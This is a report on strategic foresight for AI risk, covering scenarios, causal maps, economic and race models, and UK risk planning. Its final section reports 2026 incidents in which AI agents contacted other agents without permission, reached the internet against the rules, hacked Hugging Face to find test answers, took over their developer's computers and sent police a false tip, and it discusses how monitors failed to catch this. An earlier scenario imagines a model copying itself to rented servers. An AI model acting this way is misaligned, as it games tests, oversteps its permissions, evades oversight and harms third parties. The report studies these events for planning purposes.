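# Strategic risk foresight for AI: causal models, scenarios, signposts and decision triggers

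## What strategic foresight for AI is, and how it differs from forecasting

Strategic foresight is the practice of thinking through several ways the future could go in order to make better decisions now. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), it means working out how advances and failures in AI systems could affect companies, regulators, markets, states and the public, and deciding in advance what to watch and when to act. Some governments have units for strategic foresight, including the Centre for Strategic Futures in the Singapore prime minister's office. The centre's *Thinking About Tomorrow* says that prediction works while cause and effect follow a stable pattern, as with next quarter's procurement or a city's electricity demand, and that foresight helps when the pattern breaks.

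### Forecast, scenario, plan and deep uncertainty

Take a government that must decide in 2026 what to prepare for by 2030. The details that follow are invented, as an illustration.

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, with a date, a probability or both. For example, an adviser might tell ministers there is a 40% chance that by the end of 2030 AI systems will be able to carry out a month-long software project without human help. Anybody can check in January 2031 whether the systems can do it. If the adviser makes many forecasts at 40%, about four in ten of them should come true.

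A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, written to test plans rather than to predict. For example, a scenario might describe an unreleased AI model that copies itself in 2028 from its developer's computers to rented servers abroad. The company notices after nine days and calls three government departments, each of which believes that another is in charge. Even if nobody thinks this likely, the scenario is useful if ministers who read it discover that they have no legal power to get the servers switched off. Writers build scenarios from drivers, the factors that shape the outcome, such as chip supply or public trust. They normally write several, because readers tend to mistake a single scenario for a forecast.

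A plan sets out who will do what, by when, and with what money and powers. For example, one department might take the lead on runaway AI systems by March 2027, with a bill to let it cut off rented servers going to parliament that autumn.

The ministers face deep uncertainty when the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities or on the list of possible outcomes. Suppose a second adviser puts the 40% event at 2%, and a third says the real danger is something neither has mentioned. Averaging the two numbers would give 21%, which nobody in the room believes, and would leave out the third adviser's concern. The economist Frank Knight drew an early version of this distinction in 1921, separating risk, where people know or can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can specify neither the probabilities nor the outcomes.

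A forecast does not settle what to do, even if everybody accepts it. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, point out that a decision-maker who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether any particular action would change that chance. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, add that two people can accept the same forecast and still choose differently because they have different aims, budgets and tolerance for risk.

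### Predict, then act: the British risk register

Governments mostly prepare for emergencies by a method that critics call "predict, then act". Officials list the risks, estimate the likelihood and impact of each, and prepare for the ones that rank highest. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that governments are now treating AI the same way, and that this will serve them badly. Their main example is the British system, which is useful because a public inquiry has since examined it in detail.

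The British government keeps a secret National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. For each risk, a department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a bad but plausible version of the event, and scores it. The 2019 assessment held about 130 risks, according to the 2021 House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. Each had likelihood and impact scores from one to five, and each extra point meant a tenfold increase.

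Influenza topped the UK's public risk register from 2008 to 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* shows that the government's own papers ranked it as the most significant civil emergency risk from 2005 until the eve of COVID-19. The official estimates made that ranking hard to dispute. A 2018 briefing for the new health secretary put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and the worst-case toll at 750,000 deaths. The 2014 assessment used the same toll for influenza, and 200 deaths in a separate scenario for new infectious diseases other than influenza.

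Multiplying likelihood by impact illustrates how the two risks would have looked to a planner, although the officials compared scores and did not do this calculation. For influenza, 3% of 750,000 is 22,500 expected deaths a year. Even if the other disease struck every year, the expected toll would be 200 deaths, less than 1% of the influenza figure. Based on those two rows, a planner would have little reason to spend much on the second disease.

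COVID-19 came from a coronavirus, as in the second scenario, but spread on the scale of the first. The health department had modelled the second scenario solely on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that never spread widely enough to cause a pandemic, and the Inquiry called this a significant error. Official assessments repeatedly claimed that a national plan for SARS existed, but the Inquiry asked for it, never received it, and was not satisfied that one had ever existed. The influenza planning assumed mass illness and concentrated on coping with it, so planners gave too little thought to testing, contact tracing and isolation. Mengesha and colleagues emphasise that the preparations had not anticipated spread by people without symptoms. The strategy dated from 2011. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chairs statement M1* (2024), the chair called it outdated and said that the government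 had never properly tested it and neither applied nor adapted it when the pandemic came.

The British case is better evidence against fitting a plan to one scenario, and then not testing the plan, than against estimating likelihoods at all. The Inquiry accepted that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk, and thought it rational to have both scenarios in the assessment. It objected to using one scenario to represent every kind of pandemic. It also rejected the excuse that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen, because a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and the related disease MERS. A longer list of scenarios, drawn up by the same method, would therefore have included one.

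The officials' approach had some justification, too. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that nobody can plan for everything, that several pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff than she had, and that the system relied on building general capabilities and adapting them fast. The Inquiry preferred the Royal Academy of Engineering's advice to ministers, which was to give likelihood less weight and decide by impact and preparedness instead, because officials can seldom assess likelihood with confidence across all risks. But a department with a fixed budget that follows this advice still needs some way to decide what not to prepare for.

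### What the entry rules do to AI risks

A risk can rank high only if it is on the list, and the UK government had rules for which risks to include. Its method paper, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), confirms both of the limits that critics cite. There had to be a credible possibility of the event within the next two years, which generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 probability in the next year. (The paper gives this in one place as 0.00001%, but the correct figure is 0.001%.) Attacks could also be included, with no minimum probability, if there was credible evidence that somebody had the intent and the capability and that the country was vulnerable. Officials set other risks aside for later review, including those with too little evidence to assess.

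Mengesha and colleagues object to both limits, but the floor of 1 in 100,000 does much less harm than the two-year window. An AI catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening before 2100, spread evenly over the years, has a chance of roughly 1 in 7,400 a year, more than ten times the floor. But an accident that first becomes technically possible in 2029 has no chance of happening within two years of a 2026 assessment, however probable it is by 2030. And when an AI system accidentally escapes its developer's control, there is no attacker whose intent an official could cite, so the risk can't qualify by the second route either.

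The UK government has since changed part of this in the current register, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials now judge accidents and natural hazards over five years but keep two years for malicious risks because these change faster. The criticism of the two-year window therefore still applies to AI-enabled attacks but no longer to AI accidents. The bigger obstacle now is that the government classes AI as a chronic risk, a continuous long-term challenge like climate change, which officials assess by a separate method from sudden events. When asked in a parliamentary question in February 2026 whether the next register would include scenarios of losing control of AI, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis pointed to that chronic listing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial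 Intelligence* (2026).

Britain still has some usable plans for a risk classed as chronic. Its planners prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of power or water, so the plan for losing the water supply would apply if an AI-driven cyberattack took out a water company. These general plans help much less when the response is specific to AI, such as cutting a model off from servers it has rented. They also deal poorly with several emergencies at once. A House of Lords committee complained in November 2026 that existing plans centre on single emergencies and make too little allowance for crises that coincide or set each other off (Raj, 2026, *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report*).

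### Monitor and adapt

Strategic foresight assumes that nobody knows which future is coming. A government writes a varied set of scenarios and looks for actions that help in many of them. It then picks observable facts that would show which way things are going, and changes course when they appear. Mengesha and colleagues apply this to a model that escapes to rented servers. Without first estimating the probability, the government can suppose that the escape happened today and ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers it could use to stop the model. These questions can be answered in 2026, and the answers are the same whether the chance of escape is 40% or 2%.

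Scenario writing came out of nuclear strategy. At RAND in the 1950s, Herman Kahn wrote out step by step how a nuclear war might begin and unfold, since there were no past nuclear wars to extrapolate from. Pierre Wack brought the method into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, where his team had managers think about a jump in the oil price before the shock of 1973. Wack judged a scenario by whether it changed what managers took for granted. Later researchers also wanted a way to choose between plans. In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, also at RAND, published *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, which used computers to test policies against very large numbers of futures and search for the conditions under which each policy fails. Work of this sort led to the field of decision making under deep uncertainty, and planners have used its methods in American defence,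 financial supervision and Dutch flood protection.

Monitoring and adapting still depends on prediction, though its advocates sometimes write as if it didn't. Someone has to choose the scenarios, and that choice reflects a view of what matters. Mengesha and colleagues concede that when planners weight every scenario equally, the mix of scenarios determines how much each kind of risk counts. They cite an American set of 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism, so an action that works only against terrorism still "helps in most scenarios". Adapting also takes time. If a new legal power takes two years to pass through parliament, a warning six months before the crisis comes too late. Planners can prepare without knowing the date of a crisis, but they need a rough forecast of how fast things will move once they start.

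### How far AI resists prediction

Mengesha and colleagues argue that AI is poorly suited to forecasting because experts' timelines differ by orders of magnitude, capabilities can emerge abruptly, and nobody can reliably predict how the systems will fail.

Some of the disagreement over timelines is about words, since experts are often dating different achievements. Better definitions will not resolve all of it, because Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. The abruptness of gains in AI capability is also partly an effect of measurement, since a test that gives marks only for a complete answer will show a leap even when the underlying skill improved steadily. This may be little comfort to a regulator, because a system that can manage nine of the ten steps in a cyberattack does little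 damage until it can manage the tenth, and the danger then rises suddenly. The point about failures matters most to a planner, because a response plan has to fit the failure that occurs, and the influenza plan shows how much can go wrong when a plan fits a similar failure instead.

Forecasts are still worth using because some of what drives AI is fairly regular. Sarma and colleagues name three such inputs in a report that large language models drafted and human researchers directed and fact-checked. Computing power follows the economics of hardware, capital investment reflects the bets of people with their own money at stake, and scaling laws, the measured relations between a model's performance and the resources used to train it, have held up with some regularity.

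A forecast of computing power is not enough to plan for 2030, however, because several more steps come between computing power and a crisis: what the systems can do, how widely firms deploy them, what goes wrong, and how governments and markets react. Suppose, as an illustration, that a forecaster could get each of those four steps right to within a factor of two, and that the errors multiply. The final estimate could be sixteen times too high or too low, even if the forecast of computing power were perfect. Forecasts are thus most useful near the beginning of the sequence and scenarios towards the end. Sarma and colleagues similarly advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as point estimates to optimise around. They note that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They also acknowledge that some credible forecasters,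 including leaders of AI laboratories, expect human-level systems within one to four years, and that if those forecasters are right, events may overtake much of this preparation.

A government planning for 2030 starts with a causal model, which shows how factors affect one another, in what direction and with what delay. For example, a more capable AI model leads to wider use, and wider use leads to larger accidents. Officials use the causal model to build a scenario set, several scenarios that together cover different outcomes of the same uncertainties. They then choose signposts, observable facts that help to tell which scenario is unfolding, such as the first confirmed case of an AI model copying itself outside its developer's systems. They attach decision triggers to some signposts, and each trigger names a party and states the action it will take or the plan it will reopen. The actions,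 from drafting a law to training a response team, have to be worth taking in more than one scenario. Officials review this work at fixed dates and whenever something happens that none of the scenarios contained. In the second case, they also go back to the causal model to look for what they left out.

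## Causal models that link AI capabilities and failures to markets, regulators and states

Many effects of AI arrive several steps after their cause, so planners build a causal model (which can be a map or a set of equations) before they write scenarios. If an AI system leaks a bank's customer records, the bank loses money that week. The larger effect may come two years later, when parliament passes a law that also stops hospitals from using the system. A risk register might list data leaks and new regulation on separate lines without linking them.

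### How to build a causal map

Building a causal model starts with choosing variables. Each should be able to rise or fall, and be defined precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it has. For example, "the share of citizens who want AI development to stop" is precise enough, but "public mood" is too vague. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, defined its variables this way in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios it finished in April 2025. In those scenarios, a public backlash means that over seven in ten people in the United States, Europe and China want AI progress halted.

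The builder then draws the arrows. An arrow from A to B carries a plus sign if raising A raises B, and a minus sign if raising A lowers B. To decide whether an arrow belongs, it helps to imagine changing A alone. For example, firms that use a lot of AI may earn higher profits partly because rich firms can afford more AI, so the correlation doesn't justify an arrow from AI use to profits. The builder also marks which arrows are slow. A new data centre or law usually takes years, whereas a company can switch off a faulty product in an afternoon.

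A chain of arrows that returns to its starting point is a feedback loop. A loop with an even number of minus signs, or none, is reinforcing and amplifies a change. A loop with an odd number is balancing and opposes the change. Reinforcing loops work in both directions, so one that speeds up a boom will also speed up a slump.

Finally, the builder writes beside each arrow what supports it (a measurement, a past case, a survey of experts, a theoretical argument or a guess), because a guess and a measured effect otherwise look the same on the diagram.

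### A map with ten variables

For example, a planner in one country might use ten variables: investment in AI, the capability of the country's best systems, deployment (how widely people and firms use them), revenue, incidents, restriction (laws, official orders and halts), job loss, public opposition, rival strength (how the best foreign systems compare with the country's own) and haste (how much safety work developers skip to finish sooner).

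Investment raises capability, capability raises deployment, deployment raises revenue, and revenue pays for more investment. All four links are positive, so the loop is reinforcing. The link from investment to capability has the best support because the scaling laws are based on measurements. The link from revenue back to investment is looser because investors pay for data centres well before the revenue arrives. They act on what they expect to earn, so investment can change when their expectations do, even if revenue does not.

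Incidents have the opposite effect. More deployment leads to more incidents, unless systems become reliable faster than they spread. Incidents lead to restrictions, which reduce deployment. Because only one of these links is negative, the loop is balancing. Its speed depends on who imposes the restrictions. Companies can halt their own systems within weeks, as some did after the AI agent incidents of 2026, but legislatures take longer.

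In a slower balancing loop, deployment increases job losses, which raise public opposition and lead to restrictive laws that reduce deployment. The evidence for this loop is weak, starting with the first link. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* cites one estimate of 92 million jobs displaced and 170 million created by 2030, and another in which AI eliminates up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years. People who lose their jobs may be angry even if total employment rises. The link from opposition to law is also uncertain, because the same report expects economic distress to polarise societies and worsen political gridlock, which could prevent restrictive laws from passing.

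The loop through rivals is the longest. Rival strength raises haste, haste raises incidents, and incidents raise restriction. Restriction lowers deployment, which cuts revenue, then investment, then capability, and weaker capability at home raises the rival's relative strength. Two of these links are negative (restriction to deployment, and capability to rival strength), so the loop is reinforcing. A country that hurries because it is behind has an accident, restricts its own industry and falls further behind. The loop depends on the restriction applying only at home, so an agreement that slowed both countries equally would break it.

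Rivalry between countries adds another feedback loop. When a country hurries to develop AI, its capability rises, its rival's relative strength falls, and it has less need to hurry. This is a balancing loop, but the rival has one too, and each country's progress gives the other a reason to hurry. Together, the two balancing loops form a reinforcing loop. A planner who maps only one country would miss it and might conclude that haste fades by itself.

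A planner can't tell from the signs of the causal links alone whether deployment will rise or fall next year, because some feedback loops push it up and others push it down. The direction depends on the sizes of the effects and the delays.

### What a delay does: a toy model

Take only the growth of deployment and the restriction that it provokes. The following equation is an invented illustration, with deployment as an index and time in quarters of a year:

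Deployment next quarter = deployment now × (1 + 0.20 − 0.001 × deployment *d* quarters ago)

Without restriction, deployment would grow by 20% a quarter. The regulator responds to past deployment, with a delay *d*. Each 100 points of past deployment reduces growth by ten percentage points, so growth is zero when past deployment is 200. Deployment starts at 100 and was also 100 in every earlier quarter, so it initially grows by 10% a quarter.

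| Delay *d*, in quarters | Limit on the growth rate, 2cos(*d*π/(2*d*+1)) | What deployment does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | Climbs to 200 and stays there |
| 3 | 0.445 | Peaks near 212 in quarter 12, then settles at 200 |
| 7 | 0.209 | Peaks at 303, later at 282, and settles slowly |
| 8 | 0.185 | Peaks at 333, falls to 87, peaks again at 344, and never settles |

Deployment settles if the growth rate, here 0.20, is below the limit in the middle column. That rate is just under the limit with a delay of seven quarters and just over it with eight.

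The condition comes from the behavior of small departures from 200. Next quarter's departure equals this quarter's minus 0.20 times the departure *d* quarters ago. For the departures to swing in a regular cycle that neither grows nor shrinks, the change from one quarter to the next must match the regulator's delayed correction in both timing and size. The timing fixes the length of the cycle at 4*d* + 2 quarters, and the size fixes the growth rate at 2sin(π/(4*d*+2)), which equals 2cos(*d*π/(2*d*+1)). Below that rate the swings die out, and above it they grow until the restriction limits them. For a delay of eight quarters, the formula gives a cycle of 34 quarters, and running the equation produces peaks in quarters 16, 50 and 85.

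With an eight-quarter delay, deployment passes 200 in quarter 8 but keeps growing until quarter 16, because the regulator is still responding to the lower figures of two years before. Deployment then drops below 200 in quarter 23 and keeps falling until quarter 31, because the regulator is now responding to the earlier, higher figures. A stricter rule would not stop these swings. Doubling the rule's strength from 0.001 to 0.002 halves the level at which deployment could settle, from 200 to 100, but does not affect the stability condition. Slower growth or a faster response would help. At 10% growth a quarter, the swings die out if the regulator is no more than 15 quarters behind. At 20% the limit is seven quarters, and at 40% it is three.

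Unlike the regulator in this model, real regulators can see a trend and act on where deployment is heading, which shortens the effective delay. They also rarely loosen rules as smoothly as they tighten them, so a real slump might last longer than the equation implies. The 20% and the 0.001 are invented, so the table can't be used to predict dates.

### Asking experts: risk networks and fuzzy cognitive maps

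The quickest way to get the causal links for a model is to ask people. The World Economic Forum does this every year for its risk report. Between 12 August and 22 September 2025 it surveyed more than 1,300 experts about 33 global risks and asked, among other things, what else a risk might cause if it occurred. It uses the answers to draw a network of links between risks. Inequality was the most interconnected risk for the second year running. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th over two years but 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk between the two horizons. The Forum uses the network to support a causal chain in which people lose work to AI, inequality grows and societies polarise, similar to the jobs chain in the ten-variable map.

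The survey is good evidence of what well-connected people worry about and of which departments should be talking to each other. It is weaker evidence of causation, because a link shows only that respondents believe one risk leads to another, and many of them will have read the same news coverage. The links also don't show how long one risk takes to bring on another. Because every point in the network is a risk and every link is a way for one risk to bring on another, the network can contain reinforcing loops but no balancing ones. A reader who treated it as a full causal model would therefore expect every crisis to grow. The network also leaves out restriction, the variable that does most to slow deployment in the ten-variable map.

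A fuzzy cognitive map adds numbers to this kind of expert opinion. The political scientist Robert Axelrod introduced cognitive maps, diagrams of what people believe causes what, and in the 1980s Bart Kosko gave the variables and arrows graded values. *Systems Theoretic Techniques for Modeling, Control, and Decision Support* (2010) describes how builders draw the map from experts' knowledge of how a system behaves in different circumstances. In a common version, each variable has a level between 0 and 1 and each arrow has a weight between −1 and 1. The builder multiplies each arrow's weight by the level of the variable it starts from, adds up the results arriving at each variable, and converts each total to a new level between 0 and 1. These steps are repeated until the levels settle or start to cycle.

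The method is attractive for AI because it can combine a chip engineer's opinion with an economic indicator. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019) suggests adapting it to map the routes by which human-level AI might arrive, but offers no finished map or results. The method has two difficulties. First, averaging experts' answers can hide disagreement. Suppose three experts are asked how strongly a narrower lead over rivals increases haste, and they answer 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5. The average is 0.4, a moderate positive effect, even though one expert thinks the effect is negative. Second, a round of the calculation doesn't represent any particular length of time. The toy model settles with a delay of seven quarters but never settles with eight, so a map without a time scale can't show much about the effects of slow regulation.

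### Economic models: GATE

Economists write equations for the causal links and set the parameters from data where they can. *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, models the investment loop in detail. Investment in chips and research produces effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and more of each. This automation raises output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

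GATE also models three constraints: expanding the stock of chips quickly costs extra, research yields diminishing returns, and tasks that AI cannot yet do limit the gains from those it can. Economists call the last a Baumol effect. For example, if a factory automates everything except a final inspection by hand, its output is limited by how fast the inspectors work.

In Epoch AI's simulations, investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output, roughly fifty times the level when the model came out in March 2025. Economic growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, thought its greatest strength was how it joined AI engineering to growth economics. Epoch AI advises readers to treat the results as a qualitative description of dynamics rather than as precise predictions.

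Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the model's default settings imply world growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. The settings also imply an optimal AI investment of $25 trillion in 2025, whereas Stargate, the headline American project at the time, had commitments of $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho then added three frictions to the model: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers who cannot move to other tasks. With all three, growth still reached 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks. The first two together reduced initial investment only from 24% of world output to about 15%, far above anything seen in reality.

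Potlogea and Ho take the gap partly as a sign that the world is investing too little in AI. It could as easily be a sign that investors see obstacles the equations leave out, a possibility they also raise. Their stronger argument is that the acceleration persists when the assumptions change, and they find it hard to justify high confidence that it is impossible. But that robustness covers only the frictions included in the model. GATE does not explicitly model the slow spread of new technology through firms or the robots that manual work would need, both of which sceptics have pointed to.

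For strategic planning, GATE's larger omission is everything outside the investment loop. The technical paper, also titled *GATE* (2025), describes a single benevolent planner who makes all investment decisions to maximise long-run consumption. This planner has no rivals, and the model has no variable for accidents or public opposition. A user can cap large training runs or tax hardware and see how far automation slows, but no event inside the model can cause a government to impose such a restriction. GATE can therefore help estimate the cost of a restriction but not its likelihood.

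### Models of a race

Game theory covers how rivals respond to one another, which GATE leaves out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Because precautions slow a team down, its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster, worth 0 to every team. If it works, it is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus "enmity" to each of the others. At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

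Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader is 0.1 ahead, and enmity is 0.5, so each team values a rival's success at half its own. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, the second team can overtake only by dropping its own safety below 0.1, for an expected payoff below 0.1. Staying behind gives it a 20% chance of a rival's success, which is worth 0.1, so it has no reason to lower its safety. If the leader chose 0.3 instead, the second team would overtake with a safety level just under 0.2, because staying behind would be worth only 0.15. The leader's safety therefore equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here that is 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

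In the model, more information about capabilities can also increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities spread between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when no team knows any capability, including its own, and 67% when all capabilities are public. Adding teams usually raises the risk, and with five teams these chances are 80% and 83% respectively. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than cutting corners on safety. Only weak teams then take risks, and among many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak.

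These figures follow exactly from the assumptions and are useful for showing which assumptions determine the results. If skill matters enough relative to corner-cutting, and teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', every team in the model chooses complete safety and the race is harmless.

### From a capability to an outcome

None of these models traces a specific AI capability to a specific harm. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for models that do this for AI-enabled hacking. In its ranking of work on AI security, to which more than 20 experts contributed, tracing the effects of capabilities on society came eighth for cost-effectiveness and did not make the top ten for importance.

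One proposal is for researchers to first identify which missing capabilities now limit attackers, trace past operations from the technique used to the damage done, and record the cases in a shared dataset. Modellers would use this evidence to build "capability-outcome pathway models", which are formal or semi-formal maps with the uncertainty stated. Governments could then set thresholds based on the damage a capability is likely to lead to. Existing scores for software vulnerabilities mostly measure how easily somebody can exploit a weakness, so they are little help to a minister who needs to know whether hospitals would close.

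One example is WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017. A leaked hacking technique became a global disruption because of North Korea's aims, the computer systems of Britain's National Health Service and the fact that Bitcoin had matured enough to collect ransoms. Marking causal links with plus and minus signs handles such a case badly, because several conditions had to hold together. Suppose a hypothetical attack needs four independent conditions, three with a 50% chance of holding and one with a 5% chance. The chance that all four hold is about 0.6%. An AI tool that guarantees one of the easier conditions doubles that chance to 1.25%, while a tool that guarantees the rare one multiplies it by twenty, to 12.5%. How much an advance in AI matters therefore depends on which condition was holding attackers back.

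Gekker and colleagues concede that perfect prediction is infeasible and that analysts looking for causes will often find only associations. Attackers and defenders also adapt to each other, so a map based on past operations goes out of date. The proposal is still useful to planners because it can start from past cases.

### Upstream, core and downstream variables

A map with dozens of variables is too large to build scenarios from, so planners have to choose which ones to vary. They can choose by position in the causal chain. Upstream variables act mainly through other variables on the map, and downstream variables are mainly results. CFG used this method. It says it began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions, though its published lists name 22: nine core, ten upstream and three downstream. CFG built its scenarios by combining the core parameters, which had to be as independent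 of one another as possible so that each would add something.

Automated AI research, for example, is a core parameter. CFG defines it as AI agents that can make all of AI research and development at least three times faster. A chip shortage is upstream, because it matters mainly by making automated research less likely. Job loss, defined as AI raising American unemployment by at least five percentage points, is downstream, because it depends largely on how autonomously AI systems can work. The other core parameters include a narrow American lead over China, powerful models that anyone can download, and a binding international safety agreement.

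Sorting variables into upstream and downstream saves a lot of work, but it assumes that causes run one way, so it fails when variables form a loop. CFG puts public backlash upstream, because it makes a safety agreement more likely, and job loss downstream, as an outcome. In the ten-variable map, job loss causes public opposition, so a downstream variable affects an upstream one. A team that used only the sorted lists would describe the unemployment in each scenario but might never ask whether it changed the law. CFG wrote its scenarios year by year, which gave its writers a chance to include this effect. Adding dates to the variables does so more reliably. For example, job loss in 2028 is downstream of capability in 2027 and upstream of a law in 2030.

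Some of CFG's classifications are also debatable. It lists a sudden leap from half-automated research to superhuman AI as upstream, although such a leap requires automated research, which it lists as core. The core parameters are not fully independent either, since CFG discards a US–China arms race without automated research as unrealistic.

### Does a narrower lead reduce care?

Many maps of AI risk show close competition leading to carelessness. Armstrong and colleagues derive this link, CFG uses it when it says that a large lead could give a developer time to work on safety, and the World Economic Forum applies it to armies, which it expects to favour rapid deployment over rigorous testing for fear that rivals will move first. All three offer arguments, but none measures what developers do when a rival draws closer.

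The derivation depends on conditions that may not hold. A team must be able to see how far ahead it is. When each team in the model knows only its own capability, its safety depends on that capability and not on the gap. Precautions must also slow a team down without helping it to win. A company that sells to banks may lose more customers through an accident than through a late release, so a close competitor could lead it to take more care. The model also assumes a single race, whereas real developers release a new system every few months and remember what happened after the last one.

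Competition could even reduce deployment, one of the variables that lead to incidents. CFG expects developers in an arms race to delay selling their systems to the public. With less deployment and more haste, accidents would become less likely among customers and more likely inside laboratories and armed forces, where outsiders would be slower to notice them.

The map should include an arrow from rival strength to haste, marked with a plus sign and a note that its support is theoretical. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing how long developers test a system before release when a rival has just launched a stronger one and when none has. They would have to account for systems becoming more dangerous, which should lengthen testing regardless of what rivals do.

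### Does capability bring adoption?

Almost everyone agrees that greater AI capability leads to more deployment, but estimates of the delay differ enough to change a plan. In GATE, AI can take over a task as soon as there is enough effective compute, and, labour markets apart, the model leaves out the years that a firm spends rewriting its procedures. By contrast, *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarises a forecast which assumes, from historical experience, that productivity booms start about 20 years after a breakthrough, when about half of businesses have adopted the technology. The forecast date then depends on which breakthrough is chosen. The boom would start around 2032 if counted from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, or around 2042 if counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

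Capability only partly explains how widely AI is used today. The World Economic Forum reports that 27% of working-age people in North America use AI, against 9% in Sub-Saharan Africa, although much the same systems exist for both. It attributes such gaps to differences in access to electricity, the internet and computing infrastructure. CFG makes uptake depend on capability, which companies lead, how well the systems' safeguards work and how fierce the competition is. GATE acknowledges that regulation could keep AI out of some occupations, such as lawyer and judge.

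Firms can also adopt AI before they are ready for it. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 66% of organisations expected AI to have a significant effect on cybersecurity within a year, but only 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. In firms without such a process, a surge in use could cause incidents well before it raised productivity much, so growth statistics may be the wrong measure for planners to track when looking for AI's first effects.

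It makes sense to draw the causal arrow once and run the model with both a short and a long delay. In the toy model, if deployment grows by 5% a quarter, the regulator's response can be up to 30 quarters (seven and a half years) out of date before the swings become permanent, compared with nine months if deployment grows by 40% a quarter.

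## Following one failure through the system: the AI agent incidents of 2026

In the ten-variable map, incidents lead to restriction. A real failure in 2026 provides a test of that link. In July, hundreds of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was testing their hacking skills at the time. Over the next four months, OpenAI twice paused training, federal and state officials took action against the company, AI executives signed a pledge at the White House, and the United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI accidents. The attack did not cause all of these events.

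### What happened, and who knew when

The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026). The first sign came on 12 May, when an agent in training left a message for other agents it had no permission to contact. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Security staff repaired it and the tests resumed, but the people leading the repair did not know about the messages.

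From 11 to 13 July, agents looking for answers to the test they were taking attacked Hugging Face and got into dozens of servers and some private data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents they were. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI staff to agents that had taken control of some of the company's own research computers. OpenAI connected them to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and announced the link the next day.

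OpenAI took eight days to notice an attack by its own agents, and by then about eight weeks had passed since one of its teams first saw the behaviour behind it. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses now would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors after the attack, when it knew what to look for. The earlier alert would have helped only if staff had used it to stop the agents. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

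Outsiders have checked part of this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a shorter post of the same title, Greenblatt (2026) put the number of agents using the forbidden message board at about 1,200. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out both the sighting in May and the last week before OpenAI's alert. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for deeper inquiries in which independent researchers could run the models, interview staff and search the training data. Without that access, outsiders know much less about why the agents acted as they did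 than about what they did.

On 17 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the first under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Nine days later Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of possible incidents. Anthropic's models had also been trying to get into government websites, and one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*).

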